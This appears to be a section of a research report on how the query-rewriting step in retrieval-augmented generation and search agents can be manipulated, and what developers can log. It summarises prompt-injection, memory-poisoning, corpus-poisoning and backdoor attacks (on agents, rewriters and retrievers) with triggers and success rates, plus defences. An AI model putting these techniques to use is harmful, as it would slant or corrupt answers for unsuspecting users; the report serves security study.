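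## Who could deliberately manipulate the rewriting step?

The biases described so far can arise unintentionally, and even Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts were apparently an accident. But somebody with a motive, such as a seller who wants searches to return favourable pages, could manipulate the rewriting step deliberately. Researchers have tested several ways of tampering with the text that reaches a retriever, often with very high success rates. The most direct way would be to corrupt the rewriting model itself, but nobody seems to have published a test of that.

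The table sorts possible manipulators by what they control. The last column is mostly inference from how such products work.

| What the manipulator controls | Access needed | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions to the rewriter | A job at the company, or a way into its prompt files | Usually nothing, unless the product shows its queries |
| A prompt template that people share | An account on a public site, and people who copy the template | The template, which reads like ordinary advice |
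| The rewriter's training data or weights | A contribution to the training data, or a model that the company downloads | Nothing on most questions, and perhaps one-sided sources on a few |
| The conversation or stored memory | A way to get text into the chat or the saved notes | The text, if they scroll back or open their saved memories |
| Text added to the query on its way | Control of a plugin, proxy server or other software between the user and the retriever | Usually only the answer, which may not fit the question |

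Some of these manipulators would also have to plant documents, because a changed query can only retrieve what is already in the collection. A seller with many flattering pages online may not need to add any.

### The operator's instructions

The system's operator can manipulate the rewriting step without an attack because it writes the rewriter's prompt. An employee acting alone, or an intruder with access to the prompt files, could also change the prompt.

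No published experiment has tested a malicious operator, but Xiao and Yu showed that one added sentence can greatly change what some search agents look for. They tried only helpful sentences. A sentence telling the model to avoid critical sources might work about as well, though a model could also refuse or ignore it.

This kind of manipulation is comparatively easy to prove afterwards, because a prompt is plain text that an investigator can read.

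### Shared prompts

People also copy prompts from strangers. Sites such as GitHub and Reddit are full of ready-made instructions that promise better answers, and users or developers paste them in front of their questions. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, tested what happens when an attacker writes one of these. (AIP stands for Adversarial Instructional Prompt.)

In this threat model, the attacker publishes a harmless-looking instruction and also plants documents in the collection. The attacker can see a few of the genuine documents but can't change the user's question, the retriever or the language model. The system joins the instruction to the question before searching, and the combined text makes the retriever more likely to return the planted documents.

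The attack affects only subjects the attacker chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a user who asks about parasites gets an answer promoting a particular company's ivermectin, while a user who asks about kidney disease with the same prompt gets a normal answer. People have a reason to keep using the prompt because it works normally on other subjects. The user asking about parasites wouldn't know that a seller had chosen the drug, and the answer wouldn't look strange, since doctors prescribe ivermectin for several parasitic infections.

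Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the attack on collections about medicine, Amazon products and films, each with 12,800 to 84,459 entries. The attack succeeded in up to 95.23% of cases, and the system did at least as well as before on questions the attacker wasn't targeting.

That figure is the best result, not a typical one. The researchers had a language model adapt the collections to suit the instructions, because no existing collection did, so the attacker's documents might face stronger competition from unadapted ones. Because the attacker controls both the instruction and some of the documents, the result doesn't show how much harm a shared prompt could do by itself.

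### Text added on the way

A question often passes through other software before it reaches the retriever, such as a browser plugin or a server that logs requests. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker controls one of these and adds a short text to every question. The attacker also plants a few passages, typically as many as the retriever returns for one search.

Earlier poisoning attacks mostly required the attacker to guess what people would ask. In this attack, the attacker picks one question and a wrong answer to it, and tries to make the system give that answer whatever the user asks. In the paper's example, the question is who directed *Inception* and the wrong answer is Michael Bay.

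Across three question sets and eight language models, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer in 98.1% of cases on average. Adding text to the query without planting any passages worked in only 45.8%. An existing attack called PoisonedRAG, which only plants passages, reached 92%, but it required the attacker to know the user's question in advance.

A person who asked about kidney disease and got "Michael Bay" would notice something was wrong. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the chosen words appeared anywhere in the response, so their figure measures control over the system but is little evidence of whether anyone would believe the result. To deceive people, an attacker would probably have to target related questions, as in the ivermectin example. The researchers also expect the attack to weaken if a system strips out odd endings or checks where its documents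 came from.

Both attacks change the retriever's input, but neither compromises a learned rewriter. Wang and colleagues explicitly rule out changing the models' weights, and in both threat models the question and the added text go to the retriever together, without a model rewriting them first.

A rewriter between the user and the retriever might weaken the attack by dropping the added text as irrelevant, or by paraphrasing away the wording that matches the planted documents. It might also strengthen the attack by treating the text as part of the request and building the whole query around it. Xiao and Yu's agents often repeated a wrong name from the user's message in their searches, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

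### The conversation and stored memory

A rewriter that uses earlier messages or notes saved in memory can pick up text that an attacker put there. Saved notes are the more serious risk because they last beyond a single chat. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacks (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA) that plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans or does.

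Someone who can write to an agent's notes could mislead its later searches by adding a made-up record of a false trail. The best measurement of the effect on queries comes from Xiao and Yu, whose experiment did not involve attackers. Such a record badly misled Qwen3-Next's later searches but affected most other models much less.

Users have a better chance of catching manipulation through saved memories than most other forms, because some products let them read and delete those memories. But they would have to suspect a memory first, and they have little reason to if the product hides its queries.

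### A rewriter with a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored rewriter might handle every question well except those about the invented supplement marrowleaf, where it would always add the word "benefits". Its owner could test it on thousands of other questions and find nothing wrong.

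As of early December 2026, no published study seems to examine a stand-alone RAG rewriter with a deliberate backdoor. The closest experiments concern shopping agents, which turn a customer's request into search terms and then choose a product.

In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained such agents on a simulated shop. They added training examples in which the agent responded to a request for sneakers by including "Adidas" in its first search and then considering only Adidas products. The table shows how often the trained agents did this on 100 new requests for sneakers.

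| Poisoned training examples | Runs that showed the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 83% |
| 40 | 100% |
| 50 | 100% |

The trigger is an ordinary word, so customers would set it off without knowing, and they might not notice afterwards. With 50 poisoned examples, the agent completed 94% of the sneaker purchases, compared with 84% for an agent trained on the same number of extra clean examples. The sneakers matched the requests less well, scoring 48 out of 100 instead of 62. For requests about other products, the two agents scored almost the same.

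Yang and colleagues also tried a method for detecting backdoors in text classifiers. They set it to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases. When they didn't specify which step to inspect, it missed at least 95% of the poisoned cases.

That agent used Llama 2, which is now very old, but a September 2026 experiment got a similar result with a newer model and far fewer examples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 shopping agent on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the agent answer any request for sneakers by searching for and buying a specific $690 pair, whatever the customer's size or budget.

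The attack's success depended heavily on which two examples were used. Over 750 random pairs, it worked in 8.5% of test runs on average, and at least half of the pairs never worked. The best pair, which the researchers found by training another model to predict which pairs would succeed, worked in 91%. A company that tests its defences with randomly chosen pairs could therefore badly underestimate the risk. However, the trial runs used the same 200 clean examples as the final test, which gave the attacker a large advantage. A real attacker might not know what else the victim trains on.

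Muhamed and colleagues could predict the success of a whole run almost perfectly by checking whether the agent's first response named the expensive sneakers (a correlation of about 0.97). In the poisoned examples, that first response was the search query, so the attack largely succeeded or failed when the agent wrote it.

Models that turn questions into database commands do a similar job to a rewriter. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes an insider at a model supplier who adds a few training pairs, each linking a particular sentence to a malicious command. The model can still do well on ordinary tests. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that TrojanSQL, a later attack of this type, also needed only a few poisoned examples. A malicious database command can do more immediate damage than a slanted search because it may expose or delete records.

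### What carries over to rewriters

These experiments show that a few training examples can teach a language model to write slanted queries in response to a common word and behave normally otherwise. We can fairly safely infer that the same would work on a RAG rewriter, because both kinds of model write search terms from a request. How well it would work is much less certain, because the shopping agents also chose the product, so their success rates don't measure the effect of the query alone. For a compromised rewriter to affect the answer, a clean retriever would still have to find slanted documents, and a clean generator would have to use their claims in its answer.

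Some of the designs described earlier, such as also searching with the user's original question, would probably limit the damage. A reward that scores documents against the original question, like the one Mao and colleagues used, would discourage rewrites that change the subject. But neither that reward nor one for correct answers would do much to discourage a rewrite that stays on the subject and favours one side.

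Further training may not remove a backdoor either. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons a model before reinforcement learning and has no access to the reward or data used in that later stage. The later training can strengthen the planted behaviour, even though the people running it have no bad intentions. The backdoor in that study made the model forward users' questions to the attacker's server rather than slant searches. Still, companies commonly build search agents by applying reinforcement learning to a model that somebody else trained, so they can't assume their own training has removed any backdoor.

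Besides bias, forwarding questions also raises a privacy risk. A rewriter that can read a user's saved memories could put private details into its queries, even if nobody has planted a document. Luo and colleagues note that search providers can see every query an agent sends.

### A malicious retriever and a clean agent

A manipulator can also influence queries without changing the model that writes them. A search agent reads the results of one search before it writes the next query, so whoever controls the retriever has some control over the agent's later queries. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied this with an attacker who supplies only the retriever.

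This is a supply-chain attack, in which the victim installs a compromised component from someone else. Training a retriever is expensive, so companies often download one from a public site. In the experiment, the documents, the agent and its prompts are all clean, so an auditor who checked every document and instruction would not find the attack.

The researchers built retrievers that perform badly when a question contains a trigger, which in some tests was just the word "author" or "how". Compared with the original retrievers, the F1 score of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by less than two points without the trigger and fell by 19 to 31 points with it.

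They also tested 90 ordinary questions that already contained the word "author", such as who the author of a book is. F1 on these was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retrievers, so users could set off the backdoor by asking normal questions.

In a second attack, the retriever promoted one existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, regardless of the question's subject. For at least 99.8% of the questions with the trigger, the article appeared in the top three results of every search, even though the agent kept changing its queries. The agent also searched about one extra time per question. In a third attack, the retriever returned documents that encouraged the agent to keep searching. At the strongest setting, the agent made 78% to 88% more searches, took roughly twice as long to answer, and gave worse answers.

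The main measures cover the documents found, the number of searches and the quality of the answers. They show that a bad retriever can keep an agent searching and that the agent's new queries didn't overcome the problem, but they don't show how the wording of those queries changed.

The trigger survived the agent's rewriting because every search included the user's original question alongside the agent's new query. Keeping the original question usually protects against a bad rewrite, but here it kept the backdoor working. Dropping the question wouldn't be a reliable defence, because a rewriter could add the trigger itself by turning "Who wrote *Dracula*?" into "*Dracula* author".

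Training the retriever further on clean data didn't help much. A gap of 23 to 30 points remained between questions with and without the trigger. Xu, Hua and Xiao also found that an attacker could briefly imitate this clean-up to make the backdoor harder to detect while leaving it working. One standard detector's score fell from 46.5 to 29.3, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 50 means perfect detection.

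Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of tampering. *DisarmRAG* (2025), which describes another compromised retriever, reports that most of the retriever's scores on normal searches fell by only 1% to 2% when the attacker targeted five questions. A downloaded rewriter would create the same kind of risk, but a person could read its queries and notice a suspicious one, which isn't possible with a retriever's vectors.

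### Where security surveys place the rewriter

Recent classifications of attacks on RAG have no separate category for the rewriter. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by three components: the collection, the retriever and the generator. In its formal description, the user's query goes straight to the retriever, with no rewriter in between. All the backdoors it lists that attackers train into a model are in retrievers or generators. The closest to an attack on a rewriter is BiasRAG, which corrupts the part of a retriever that turns a query into a vector, so that certain queries bring up biased material about a demographic group.

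*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists more places where security can fail, including storage on a user's device, but it doesn't list rewriting.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues counted 64 papers on attacks. Of these, 42 mainly study poisoning the collection, 16 study extracting private information, and only five study interfering with the search itself. Three of those five examine altering the query from outside, and the other two examine compromising the retriever. Corrupting the rewriter would also count as interfering with the search, because that category includes any attack that changes the query, the ranking or the retriever.

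Existing categories can also make it hard to see what an attack does to the query. Xu, Zhang and colleagues classify both AIP and PIDP as poisoning, because both plant documents, and list PIDP's change to the query as a secondary feature. Tran and colleagues classify AIP as a backdoor that the attacker activates without changing the model. Someone looking for research on manipulated queries could easily miss both attacks.

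Work on agents comes closer. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) divides backdoors into those that affect planning, memory and tool use, and traces how a corrupted output at one step becomes an input to the next. A slanted query would fit this scheme. Luo and colleagues treat query writing as part of planning, and found that only nine of 34 studies on the security of research agents involved planning. None considered an attacker who controls the supply chain. Their survey excludes backdoors in model weights unless they act directly on the research process, as a backdoored rewriter would.

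## Does rewriting block poisoned documents or help them spread?

Corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a searchable collection, succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted text and the generator repeats it or follows instructions in it. Rewriting mostly affects retrieval. Attackers usually tune planted text to a question they expect, so a rewriter that changes the question might accidentally prevent the retriever from finding that text.

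Some attacks fail after a paraphrase, but most of those that researchers have tested survive, and attackers can train theirs to survive. In a search agent, rewriting can help the attacker, because the agent may pick up an idea from one planted document and search for more about it.

### What happens when the wording changes

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 poisoning attacks under the same conditions. Its benchmark, RSB, has 100 targeted questions for each type of attack. A dense retriever returned five documents from a collection of millions, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

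One defence they tested was paraphrasing, in which GPT-4o-mini reworded the question before the search. The generator also received the paraphrase instead of the original question, whereas in the rewrite-retrieve-read sequence it still reads the original.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of seven of the attacks on three question sets, before and after paraphrasing. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the retriever. The last two attacks work only when the question contains a trigger.

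| Attack | What the attacker wants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | A false answer | 62 → 62 | 81 → 79 | 81 → 73 |
| Prompt injection (black-box) | A false answer | 94 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 90 → 87 |
| AGGD | A false answer | 51 → 60 | 82 → 78 | 63 → 59 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | A false answer | 89 → 96 | 100 → 99 | 76 → 77 |
| JamOracle | A refusal to answer | 87 → 97 | 95 → 96 | 62 → 57 |
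| AgentPoison | A refusal when the trigger appears | 99 → 48 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 32 |
| Phantom | A refusal when the trigger appears | 0 → 30 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 22 |

Paraphrasing barely affected PoisonedRAG, whose planted text closely resembles the expected question. A paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and a dense retriever compares meanings, so the planted text still ranks near the top. The planted text also had little competition, because for most of the Natural Questions targets, the top five results normally included only one text that supported the right answer.

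The 62% success rate is lower than the 92% that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured for the same attack, probably in part because of the model that wrote the planted text. The rate rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the text instead of GPT-4o-mini.

AgentPoison is the clearest case of rewriting hindering an attack. The attack depends on an exact string, which a model may drop or change when it rewords the question. Paraphrasing cut AgentPoison's success from 100% to 19% on SQuAD, but only to 81% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

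Paraphrasing appears to turn Phantom from harmless to fairly successful, which is odd because the retriever returned none of its planted text on Natural Questions without paraphrasing. The most likely explanation is that when the attacker wants a refusal, the benchmark counts any "I don't know" as a success. Zhang, Xin and colleagues mention that adding triggers to questions often made the model reply "I don't know" without any attack, so they kept only questions where this didn't happen. Paraphrasing changed those questions again and probably brought back some of the refusals. If so, part of AgentPoison's remaining 48% also comes from confusion about the question, and paraphrasing stopped more of that attack than the table shows.

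That can't explain why AGGD and CorruptRAG-AS gained 9 and 7 points on Natural Questions, since both attacks target a specific false answer. A paraphrase may happen to resemble the planted text more than the original question did. But with 100 questions, differences of this size could also be due to chance, and both attacks did slightly worse on HotpotQA.

Adding correct documents worked much better than changing the query. For each target question from Natural Questions, adding five texts that supported the right answer cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. This test favored the defender because each added text began with the question's own words. Paraphrasing the question after adding five texts raised the attack's success from 11% to 17%, perhaps because the new wording didn't match the helpful texts as well.

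### Systems that write their own queries

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also attacked complete systems that choose their own search queries. One of these, RQ-RAG, clarifies questions and splits them into smaller ones. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded slightly more often against RQ-RAG than against the plain system (70% vs. 62%), while prompt injection succeeded less often (71% vs. 94%), as did JamOracle (11% vs. 87%). RQ-RAG also decides whether to search at all, so its queries may not account for all of these differences.

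IRCoT uses its own draft answer to search again, but the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded against it 60% of the time. IRCoT stops searching once the draft contains an answer, so a convincing false answer from the first search can prevent later searches that might have corrected it.

The safest system, FLARE, often avoided poisoned documents by not searching. It retrieves documents only when the model's confidence in its draft appears low, which cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 11%. A rewriter that can output "None" instead of a query, like the one Ma and colleagues trained, could offer similar protection. But without a search, the model has to answer from its training, and FLARE answered only 65% of these questions correctly.

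### Rewriting in a conversation

Another test in the same benchmark looks more encouraging. For each targeted question, a language model wrote a five-turn conversation that led up to it. The last message asked for the same information in different words, using pronouns for things the user had already named. A rewriter turned this message into a standalone question, and the system searched with that.

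The table compares single questions with conversations, using the Natural Questions dataset and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. The retrieval score (F1) is 1 when the retriever returns all the planted texts and nothing else, and 0 when it returns none of them.

| Attack | Success, single question | Success, conversation | Retrieval score, single question | Retrieval score, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
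| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 44% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Prompt injection (black-box) | 94% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| JamOracle | 87% | 21% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Retrieval scores fell by roughly a third or more, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues credit the rewriting step, which they say makes planted text harder to retrieve by changing the query. But the simulated user's last message had to differ significantly in wording from the question the attacker expected, while the rewriter was prompted to change as little as possible. The user's new wording may therefore have lowered the scores as much as the rewriter did.

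The generator's input also included the earlier turns of the conversation. The model that wrote those turns had access to the correct answer, so the assistant's earlier replies may have hinted at it. This could help explain why prompt injection's success fell by more than four-fifths while its retrieval score fell by less than half.

AgentPoison's 30% is also misleading, because the retriever returned none of its planted text. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the generator, the figure was 70%, again with no planted text retrieved. The generators would presumably have refused anyway, so JamOracle's results in conversations probably include some such refusals too.

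The experiment shows that attacks tuned to one wording are much less effective in a realistic conversation, but a rewriter may not protect as well against an attacker who expects people to phrase questions in different ways.

### Attacks that survive rewording

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that even slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of older attacks, a bigger loss than most attacks suffered in RSB. *Confundo* points in particular to methods that fit the planted text to one exact question, such as PR-Attack and Joint-GCG, neither of which was among RSB's 13 attacks.

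They then trained a language model to write planted text without this weakness. They rewarded the model for text that a retriever is likely to return, that changes the answer as intended, that still works when the user rewords the question, and that reads naturally. The attacker needs no access to the target system, because the training uses stand-in retrievers and generators. Developers train rewriters in a similar way, except that the attacker optimizes the documents.

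Before training, a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters rarely wrote effective planted text. Afterwards, it outperformed attacks designed for a single purpose, with up to 1.68 times their success at producing false answers, 6 times at slanting opinions and 1.78 times at making the system state invented facts. Real systems also cut documents into short pieces before indexing them, which can split planted text in two, and the training addressed this problem as well. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from surviving rewording.

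Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rewording separately in *InceptionRAG*. Their attack plants two documents that don't state the false answer individually, so the generator reaches it only by combining them. This helps the attack get past filters that check documents one at a time, but the attack seems fragile because it would fail if a rewritten query didn't retrieve both documents.

To check this, the researchers planted documents written for the original question and then searched with five paraphrases of that question. For example, "How many episodes are in Chicago Fire Season 4" became "What's the episode count for season 4 of Chicago Fire?"

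| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever returned both planted documents after rewriting | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| System gave the false answer without rewriting | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Rewriting offered practically no protection at the retrieval stage, partly because the instructions required each paraphrase to keep the exact meaning without adding or removing conditions. All five versions of the example still contained "Chicago Fire" and "episode", and the planted text only had to match words like these.

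The second row comes from tests with the original wording, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the system gave the false answer after rewriting. They also tested the paraphrases with only one retriever, which returned ten documents per search.

Luo and colleagues cite InceptionRAG as evidence that query rewriting is not a reliable defence. That seems right for paraphrasing but may not hold for other forms of rewriting. A system that splits a question and answers each part from its own search might never give the generator both planted documents together. In a related test, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each document separately and take a majority vote. This lowered the attack's success but also reduced accuracy on questions that require several documents.

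Rewriting might also slightly help planted text in systems that match words, such as BM25. Attackers often use language models to write such text, and rephrased questions weakened BM25's preference for human writing in tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues. Those tests did not include attacks.

### How planted text gets into the next query

Because a search agent reads documents between queries, planted text can affect its later searches as well as its answer.

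Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe a user who asks an agent about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to claim that mainstream fusion has failed and that sonofusion, a fringe idea involving sound waves, is taking over. The damage can then spread in a loop:

1. The agent runs a first search to plan its work, and the results include a planted document about sonofusion.
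2. The agent takes sonofusion to be an important part of the subject and adds a subtask about it.
3. It writes queries for that subtask. These contain the attacker's term, so planted documents rank higher than they did for the user's question.
4. The agent summarizes what it finds, and the new documents seem to confirm the first one.
5. The summary suggests further subtasks, which lead to more searches of the same kind.

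In the run that Pan and colleagues describe, they classified 77% of the agent's subtasks as poisoned.

An example shows why the change of query matters so much. It reuses the invented supplement marrowleaf and the word-counting retriever, with the top two documents in bold. The attacker sells a brand called Sunpetal and has planted documents C and D.

| Document | User's question: "Which marrowleaf brand is best?" | Agent's next query: "clarity score results" |
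|---|---|---|
| A. "The best marrowleaf brand for purity is Greenroot." | **3** | 0 |
| B. "Greenroot is also the cheapest marrowleaf brand." | 2 | 0 |
| C. "The best marrowleaf brand has a high clarity score." | **3** | **2** |
| D. "Clarity score results: Sunpetal comes first." | 0 | **3** |

Document D shares no words with the user's question, so a single search could not have found it. After reading document C, the agent searches for the brands' clarity scores, and both results come from the attacker. This second query doesn't look suspicious, because anyone who believed that clarity scores mattered would want to see them.

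Luo and colleagues also argue that, with real agents, the attacker's page doesn't have to be relevant to the user's question, as long as some later query can find it. They describe an attack called KidnapRAG that plants some documents to be retrieved by the first search, others to prompt the agent to write a new query, and the rest to supply the evidence that the new query finds.

A mistaken idea probably harms a search most when the collection contains documents that support it, as the experiments with wrong hints suggested. An attacker can supply both the idea and the documents.

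### How much of a report can change

Pan and colleagues measured the effect on GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, using 25 questions on five kinds of topic. For each question they chose a false or misleading narrative and wrote five documents that appeared to support one another. The agent received a fixed number of documents, so each planted document it received displaced a real web page.

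To score a report, a language model extracted 30 claims and judged which of them matched a claim in the planted documents. Claims carried different weights, from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject:

score = (total weight of the matching claims) / (total weight of all the claims)

For example, a report with one matching framing claim and two unaffected factual claims would score 8 / (8 + 4 + 4), or 50%.

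With all five documents planted, the average score was 26.4%, meaning that about a quarter of the weighted content matched the attacker's documents. Trend forecasts were the most vulnerable at 35.1%, followed by factual surveys at 33.5%. Comparisons of methods were the least vulnerable at 14.2%, perhaps because they leave less room for one overall story. Reports on controversial issues scored only 18.2%, which is surprising because such topics are so open to argument.

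These percentages are rough. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and a claim counted if it matched anything in the planted documents. Those documents started from uncontroversial premises to seem credible, so some of the matching claims may have been true. The simulation also left out real search engines' spam filters and signals such as a site's reputation. Pan and colleagues therefore advise reading the score as an upper limit.

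Their most informative experiment separates the effect of the agent's subtasks from the effect of the planted documents. They saved the subtask lists the agent wrote when one document was planted and when five were, then reran each list with either one or five planted documents available to the searches.

| Subtasks taken from a run with | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
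|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the less affected list, adding four more planted documents did not change the score, presumably because the agent's queries rarely retrieved them. With the more affected list, a single planted document raised the score to 22.8%. The attack's success therefore depended largely on what the agent chose to investigate.

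The exact figures may not be very stable. The bottom-right cell differs by three points from the 26.4% in the main test, which used almost the same conditions. That difference is still much smaller than the gap between the two rows.

### What deeper research changed

Deeper research did not increase the total damage. Pan and colleagues planted three documents and ran the agent at four depths, where each extra level adds a cycle of planning and searching. The score stayed between 13% and 16%, although their account of the attack suggests that contamination builds up from round to round.

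The false material took a different form in deeper reports. Shallow reports tended to present the whole subject from the attacker's point of view, which a careful reader might notice. From the second level on, more of the material appeared as ordinary factual statements. In a report on industrial policy, for instance, the agent framed the topic around market neutrality and strategic vulnerability at the second level. At the fourth level, it presented the same narrative as mechanisms and measurements.

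This is a problem for anyone who treats depth as a sign of quality. The agent had summarized its own summaries several times, and each time it could keep a claim but drop the argument that made it look one-sided.

Rewording still gave some protection. On a smaller set of ten questions, paraphrasing the queries lowered the attack's score from 38.5% to 24.6%, though root query anchoring, which keeps reminding the agent of the user's original question, helped more. The older PoisonedRAG attack scored 23.0% on the same questions without any defence, so planted text can do some damage in an agent even when it isn't designed to influence the plan.

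### A made-up way to compare products

FORGE's documents argue for false claims, which a fact-checker could look up. Luo and colleagues tested an attack that is harder to object to, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker only introduces a made-up measure for comparing products, much like the clarity score above, and publishes no instructions to the agent.

In the study's 3,520 research runs, all in an offline sandbox, the researchers compared agenda seeding with prompt injection and generative engine optimization (GEO), two better-known approaches, on the same budget. Prompt injection hides commands in a page. In GEO, site owners reword their pages so that AI search products are more likely to feature them. Both had almost no effect, while agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports.

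Earlier research on generative engine optimization (GEO) reported that it could make a page up to 40% more visible in generated answers. But most of those tests used a single round of ranking, and an agent that searches many times has more chances to find other sources. A persuasive page about a product competes with every other page about that product, but a page that makes up a new measure can change the comparison itself, because the agent then needs to find out how each product performs on that measure, and genuine reviews don't mention it.

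The attack also evades the usual defences. Filters that look for commands miss the bait because it contains none. Comparing the agent's new queries with the original question doesn't help either, because a question about how products score is on topic. Provenance tagging, a defence that Luo and colleagues propose, fails when the attacker spreads the bait across several websites.

The attacker's product was the top recommendation in one of every four to six reports. A seller would probably be delighted with that rate, especially if readers had no reason to suspect the measure behind the recommendation. The experiment didn't test how often this would work on the open web, where a new page might never appear in the agent's results.

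### When rewriting protects and when it spreads the damage

Rewriting protects best against attackers who depend on exact words. It can remove a trigger from the query, or change the wording so that the search misses text planted for one phrasing. The attacker also may not know which rewriter a company uses. Rewriting protects less when the attacker trains for many phrasings, or when the rewrite has to keep names and other important words that also appear in the planted text.

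Repeated searching can also protect a system by bringing in genuine sources. Luo and colleagues describe research on an attack called Breadcrumbing, which found that agents often follow up and cross-check, so other pages dilute the influence of a single planted one. But the attack became much more successful when the attacker could add a result to every search and coordinate the content of those results. In HAE-GEO, another study they describe, searching over several rounds made agents better at resisting planted evidence overall but no better at recognizing it.

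The RSB results with added correct documents suggest the same. A rewrite that finds several independent sources with the right answer should help even if it also finds the planted document. This gives more protection on well-documented subjects than on obscure products or new events, where the attacker may have written most of what exists.

Sometimes a rewriter makes little difference because many queries retrieve the poisoned page. An attack called WARP changes about 13 words on a forum or question-and-answer page that research agents already find often. According to Luo and colleagues, three open-source research systems retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. The attacker did not need to know the user's question or guess how the agent would rephrase it.

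Rewriting spreads the damage when an agent bases its next searches on an unsupported idea from a poisoned document. The risk is greatest if the attacker has also planted pages for those searches to find. A pipeline that writes all its queries before reading any documents is safer in this respect, because its rewriter sees only the user's question. But the pipeline also can't follow up on real discoveries, such as a report that a bridge closed because of cracks.

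## Can the rewriting step be seen, logged and audited?

The big AI companies show most rewritten queries to developers who build on their models, but people who use the finished products often see only the sources. An auditor needs more than either group usually gets, such as the rewriter's instructions and the documents a search returned but the answer did not cite.

### What developers can see

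Developers use these models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. They send a question with web search switched on, the model writes its own queries, and the API returns the answer with a record of the search.

The table compares three web search tools and Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for searching a company's own documents. It draws on the 2026 developer guides from OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's *Web search tool*, and Microsoft's *Query a knowledge base using the retrieve action or MCP endpoint*.

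| Service | Queries returned | Documents returned | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | "Usually (but not always)" | Every address the model consulted, on request | Some queries may be missing |
| Anthropic web search | Each query | Address, title and date of each result, with the page text encrypted | Developers can drop some searches from the record |
| Google Search in Gemini | The queries the model ran | The pages the answer cites | No full list of results |
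| Azure AI Search | Each query, if the developer asks for the record | Document identifiers, linked to the search that found them | Nothing on why the model wrote those queries |

OpenAI's record also has separate entries for opening a page and for searching within one. These can help an auditor work out whether an agent never found a piece of evidence or found it and didn't open it, a distinction that mattered a lot in Xiao and Yu's experiments. But if an entry has no query, the auditor can't tell what the model searched for.

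In Anthropic's example, the model writes that it will look up when Claude Shannon was born, then searches for "claude shannon birth date". The developer can see which pages the search returned but can read only quotations of up to 150 characters each from the pages the answer cites. To check the rest of the text, someone has to visit the pages, which may have changed by then.

In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write a small program that runs searches and filters the results before the model reads them, so a page can appear in the results without ever reaching the model. Developers can also leave these searches out of the response, which removes the queries along with the raw results. The response includes both by default.

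In Google's example, "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The response includes the rewritten query and links to the cited pages, but not the other pages the search found. An odd query is therefore easy to spot, but it is hard to tell what a normal-looking one left out. Google charges developers for each query its newer models run, so they can use the bill to roughly check whether a log is complete.

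Azure's record is more detailed, but developers have to request it. Microsoft's sample shows a planning step followed by two searches, each for "List of companies in the financial sector according to SEC GICS classification". The search of a finance collection found 26 matches, and the search of a healthcare collection found 17.

That query contains a mistake. The SEC, the US financial regulator, doesn't use GICS, which belongs to two private companies, MSCI and S&P. The sample record doesn't include the user's question, so it can't show whether the user or the model made the error. The planning entry records only how much text the model read and wrote and how long it took. Newer records also include the model's name.

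The model processed 2,302 tokens before writing these queries, far more than one question would need. Microsoft says the planner also receives the conversation history, and describes the step, which was still a preview feature in mid-2026, as "automated and not customizable". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar service that sends developers the planned actions and their target sources while the search is running.

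### What users and their employers can see

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, displays its search queries unusually clearly. Microsoft says that the citations section of an answer shows the exact queries Copilot sent to Bing, but that these queries are not available in the Copilot Chat pane inside Microsoft 365 apps.

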